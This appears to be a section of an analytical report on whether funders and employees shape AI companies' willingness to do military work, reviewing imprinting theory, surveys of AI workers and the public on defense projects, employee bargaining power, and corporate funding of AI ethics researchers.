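The theory is hard to test because it can explain almost any outcome. Its supporters can attribute a lasting promise to a strong founding imprint and a broken one to a sensitive period. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use about 14 months after ChatGPT turned it into a consumer business. A supporter could count those months as a single transition, while a skeptic could say that the company simply wanted government customers. To test the theory, researchers would have to specify in advance which events count and how long their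 effects last.

It is also unclear what a military funder would imprint on the people it funds. Ten years of Army work might make engineers more accepting of weapons, or it might only give them a habit of testing machines in rough conditions. Becker (2025), in *Mechanisms of Organizational Imprinting*, writes that scholars still know little about how imprinting happens, even when the influence comes from the founder.

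### AI workers' views on defense work

The most relevant survey of AI workers is from 2020, before ChatGPT and the Pentagon's contracts with AI labs. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) surveyed US professionals with AI skills for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. The researchers used LinkedIn to find people in six metropolitan areas and emailed about 4,000 of them between March and May 2020, but only 160 replied.

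Of the 140 people who answered the main question, 38% felt positive about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. Asked to explain in their own words, they most often cited the chance to do good, often for their country, as a reason to do such work, and fear of causing harm as a reason not to.

Aiken and colleagues also ran an experiment in which each person read about one of several imaginary contracts and said whether they would work on it. Eighteen of 21 people (86%) were willing to work on a US project to predict extreme weather for disaster relief, compared with eight of 19 (42%) for a project to make US soldiers more effective with augmented reality headsets. These groups were tiny, and the headsets were a mild example of battlefield work. Opinions on a weapon that picks its own targets could be very different.

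Across all the survey's scenarios, 36% of respondents said they would express interest in joining the project if their employer bid for the contract, 24% would do nothing and 20% would avoid working on it. Very few said they would resign or protest in public. This is compatible with what happened at Google in 2018, when fewer than 5% of Alphabet's workforce signed the Maven petition. A protest can succeed even if most employees are neutral, as long as managers care about the people who object.

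In a larger survey, the research organization RAND asked software engineers more directly about weapons. In 2021 it collected 1,178 responses, including from graduates of top computer science programs and employees of Silicon Valley companies and defense contractors. According to CSET, which later compared the two surveys, most of RAND's respondents were comfortable with many military uses of AI, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. Many were also concerned about AI that recommends lethal force but leaves the decision to a person, a use that Anthropic's limits allowed.

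Both surveys had low response rates, about 4% for CSET's and 1.1% for RAND's. Aiken and colleagues found that respondents resembled other AI professionals in location and employer size, but they may have had different opinions about the military. CSET describes its survey as measuring behavior because it asked about willingness to work on projects. This is an overstatement, since refusing a hypothetical contract had no consequences for respondents.

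There seems to be no comparable survey of AI workers from 2025 or 2026. Open letters can't replace one, because people who agree with their employer have little reason to sign. Almost a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed the letter supporting Anthropic, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Groups of workers that included Amazon and Microsoft staff also urged their companies to refuse the Pentagon's terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). These appeals show that workers at several companies objected, but not how many of their colleagues agreed.

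Newer polls cover the general public. On February 25, 2026, the day after Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, pollsters questioned 1,976 US adults. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 53% said AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29% said they must give the military full access. Nearly half supported research on AI-controlled weapons but not their deployment.

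These opinions depend partly on what other countries do. In a Gallup poll, 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but opinions shifted when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was building them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Among the AI professionals in the 2020 survey, a growing foreign threat would have made 40% of those already positive about Pentagon work more willing to do it, but only 9% of those who were negative. Executives who justify military contracts by pointing to China may therefore mostly persuade employees who already favored such work.

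### Employees' bargaining power

Employees need some power over managers to act on their beliefs. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) reviewed campaigns from 2013 to 2019 and attributed their successes to a shared culture and a shortage of skilled people. He quotes Demis Hassabis, who said in 2019 that "researchers individually have a lot of power" because companies could not find enough of them.

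One of Belfield's cases involves KAIST, the South Korean university whose team won DARPA's robotics finals in 2015. In April 2018, 50 researchers promised to boycott it over a joint center with the arms company Hanwha Systems, which they feared would develop autonomous weapons. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons. The signatories gave up little by boycotting KAIST, which had a lot to lose because it depends on foreign collaborators.

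Belfield used research on labor bargaining to ask when pressure from employees works. Employees have more leverage when they are hard to replace and when their employer sells to consumers, who can be embarrassed by what it does or take their business elsewhere. He therefore expected Google to be more vulnerable than Palantir, which relies on a few large clients. Nondisclosure agreements and the lack of unions work against employees. He also cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers.

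The paper explains past victories better than it proves that activism caused them. Belfield chose prominent campaigns, and some of the results have other explanations. Google, for example, lacked required certifications when it left the JEDI cloud competition. A stronger test would include protests that failed and companies that dropped military work without a protest.

Belfield warned that a growing supply of trained people could weaken employees' position, and that newcomers who had not met at the same small conferences might be less united. Nolan described Google's employees as being in a weaker position in 2026, which fits this warning. It fits less well with the appendix to Belfield's paper, where he treats employees, managers and the government as three players who must all agree before AI companies work widely on autonomous weapons. Google's managers signed a classified agreement without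 their employees' consent, so the employees could at most make the decision harder.

### Corporate money in AI ethics

A funder's influence might extend beyond the people on its payroll to academics who study the ethics of AI. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, checked the CVs and websites of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for money from large technology companies. They could determine the funding of 33 who had published at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015. Of these, 19 (58%) had received grants or awards from the companies at some point. Including past jobs and support during their training raised the number to 32.

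Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with the tobacco industry, whose research council gave universities hundreds of millions of dollars. The industry's lawyers refused to fund proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive, but paid for research on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. Historians know this because lawsuits forced the industry to release its documents. Abdalla and Abdalla had no such documents from technology companies and do not accuse them of deliberate manipulation. They argue that professors who need grants will adjust their research questions to suit their funders, even if nobody asks them to.

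The study shows that the professors had financial ties to the companies, but not that the ties changed anyone's conclusions. Its tables also suggest that the companies did not single out ethics researchers, because 48 of the 83 AI professors with known funding (58%) had received company money, the same share as among ethics researchers. The companies may have been paying for AI research in general. The study counts a small award from years ago the same as a large current grant, and the paper cautions that four elite universities do not represent all of academia.

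A better test would compare what funded and unfunded researchers wrote about the same company. Google itself used this kind of reasoning when it dismissed critical research by a nonprofit, the Campaign for Accountability, because the group took money from Google's rival Oracle.

### Shared values before the money

Even a perfect match between funders' values and companies' behavior would not prove that the funders caused it. A founder who admires the armed forces might raise money from the CIA's venture fund, while a founder who distrusts them raises it from a philanthropist who opposes autonomous weapons. If the first company sells targeting software ten years later and the second refuses to, the funders may have changed nothing, because each founder chose a funder who already agreed with them. Funders also choose whom to back, and the CIA's fund would probably not have backed the second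 founder.

Employees select their employers in the same way. In the 2020 survey, some said that concerns about working with the Pentagon had affected where they worked or which projects they took. People who had worked for companies with Pentagon contracts were more positive about such work, perhaps because the experience had reassured them or because people with objections had stayed away. Only 17% always knew who funded their projects. A funder is unlikely to win over people who don't know it is funding them, though it can still influence them through the problems they are given.

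Researchers could separate influence from selection by comparing applicants who narrowly won a military grant with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups would have had similar values when they applied, so the funding would probably explain any later difference in their policies on weapons. The comparison would require dozens of companies and many years of records. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and they are not independent cases because they share investors, former employees and one very large military customer.

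Researchers would also need to know what each company agreed to, and most of that is secret. Many of the pages that The Intercept obtained by suing are heavily redacted. Of the eight companies on the Pentagon's classified networks, only OpenAI seems to have published any of its contract's wording.
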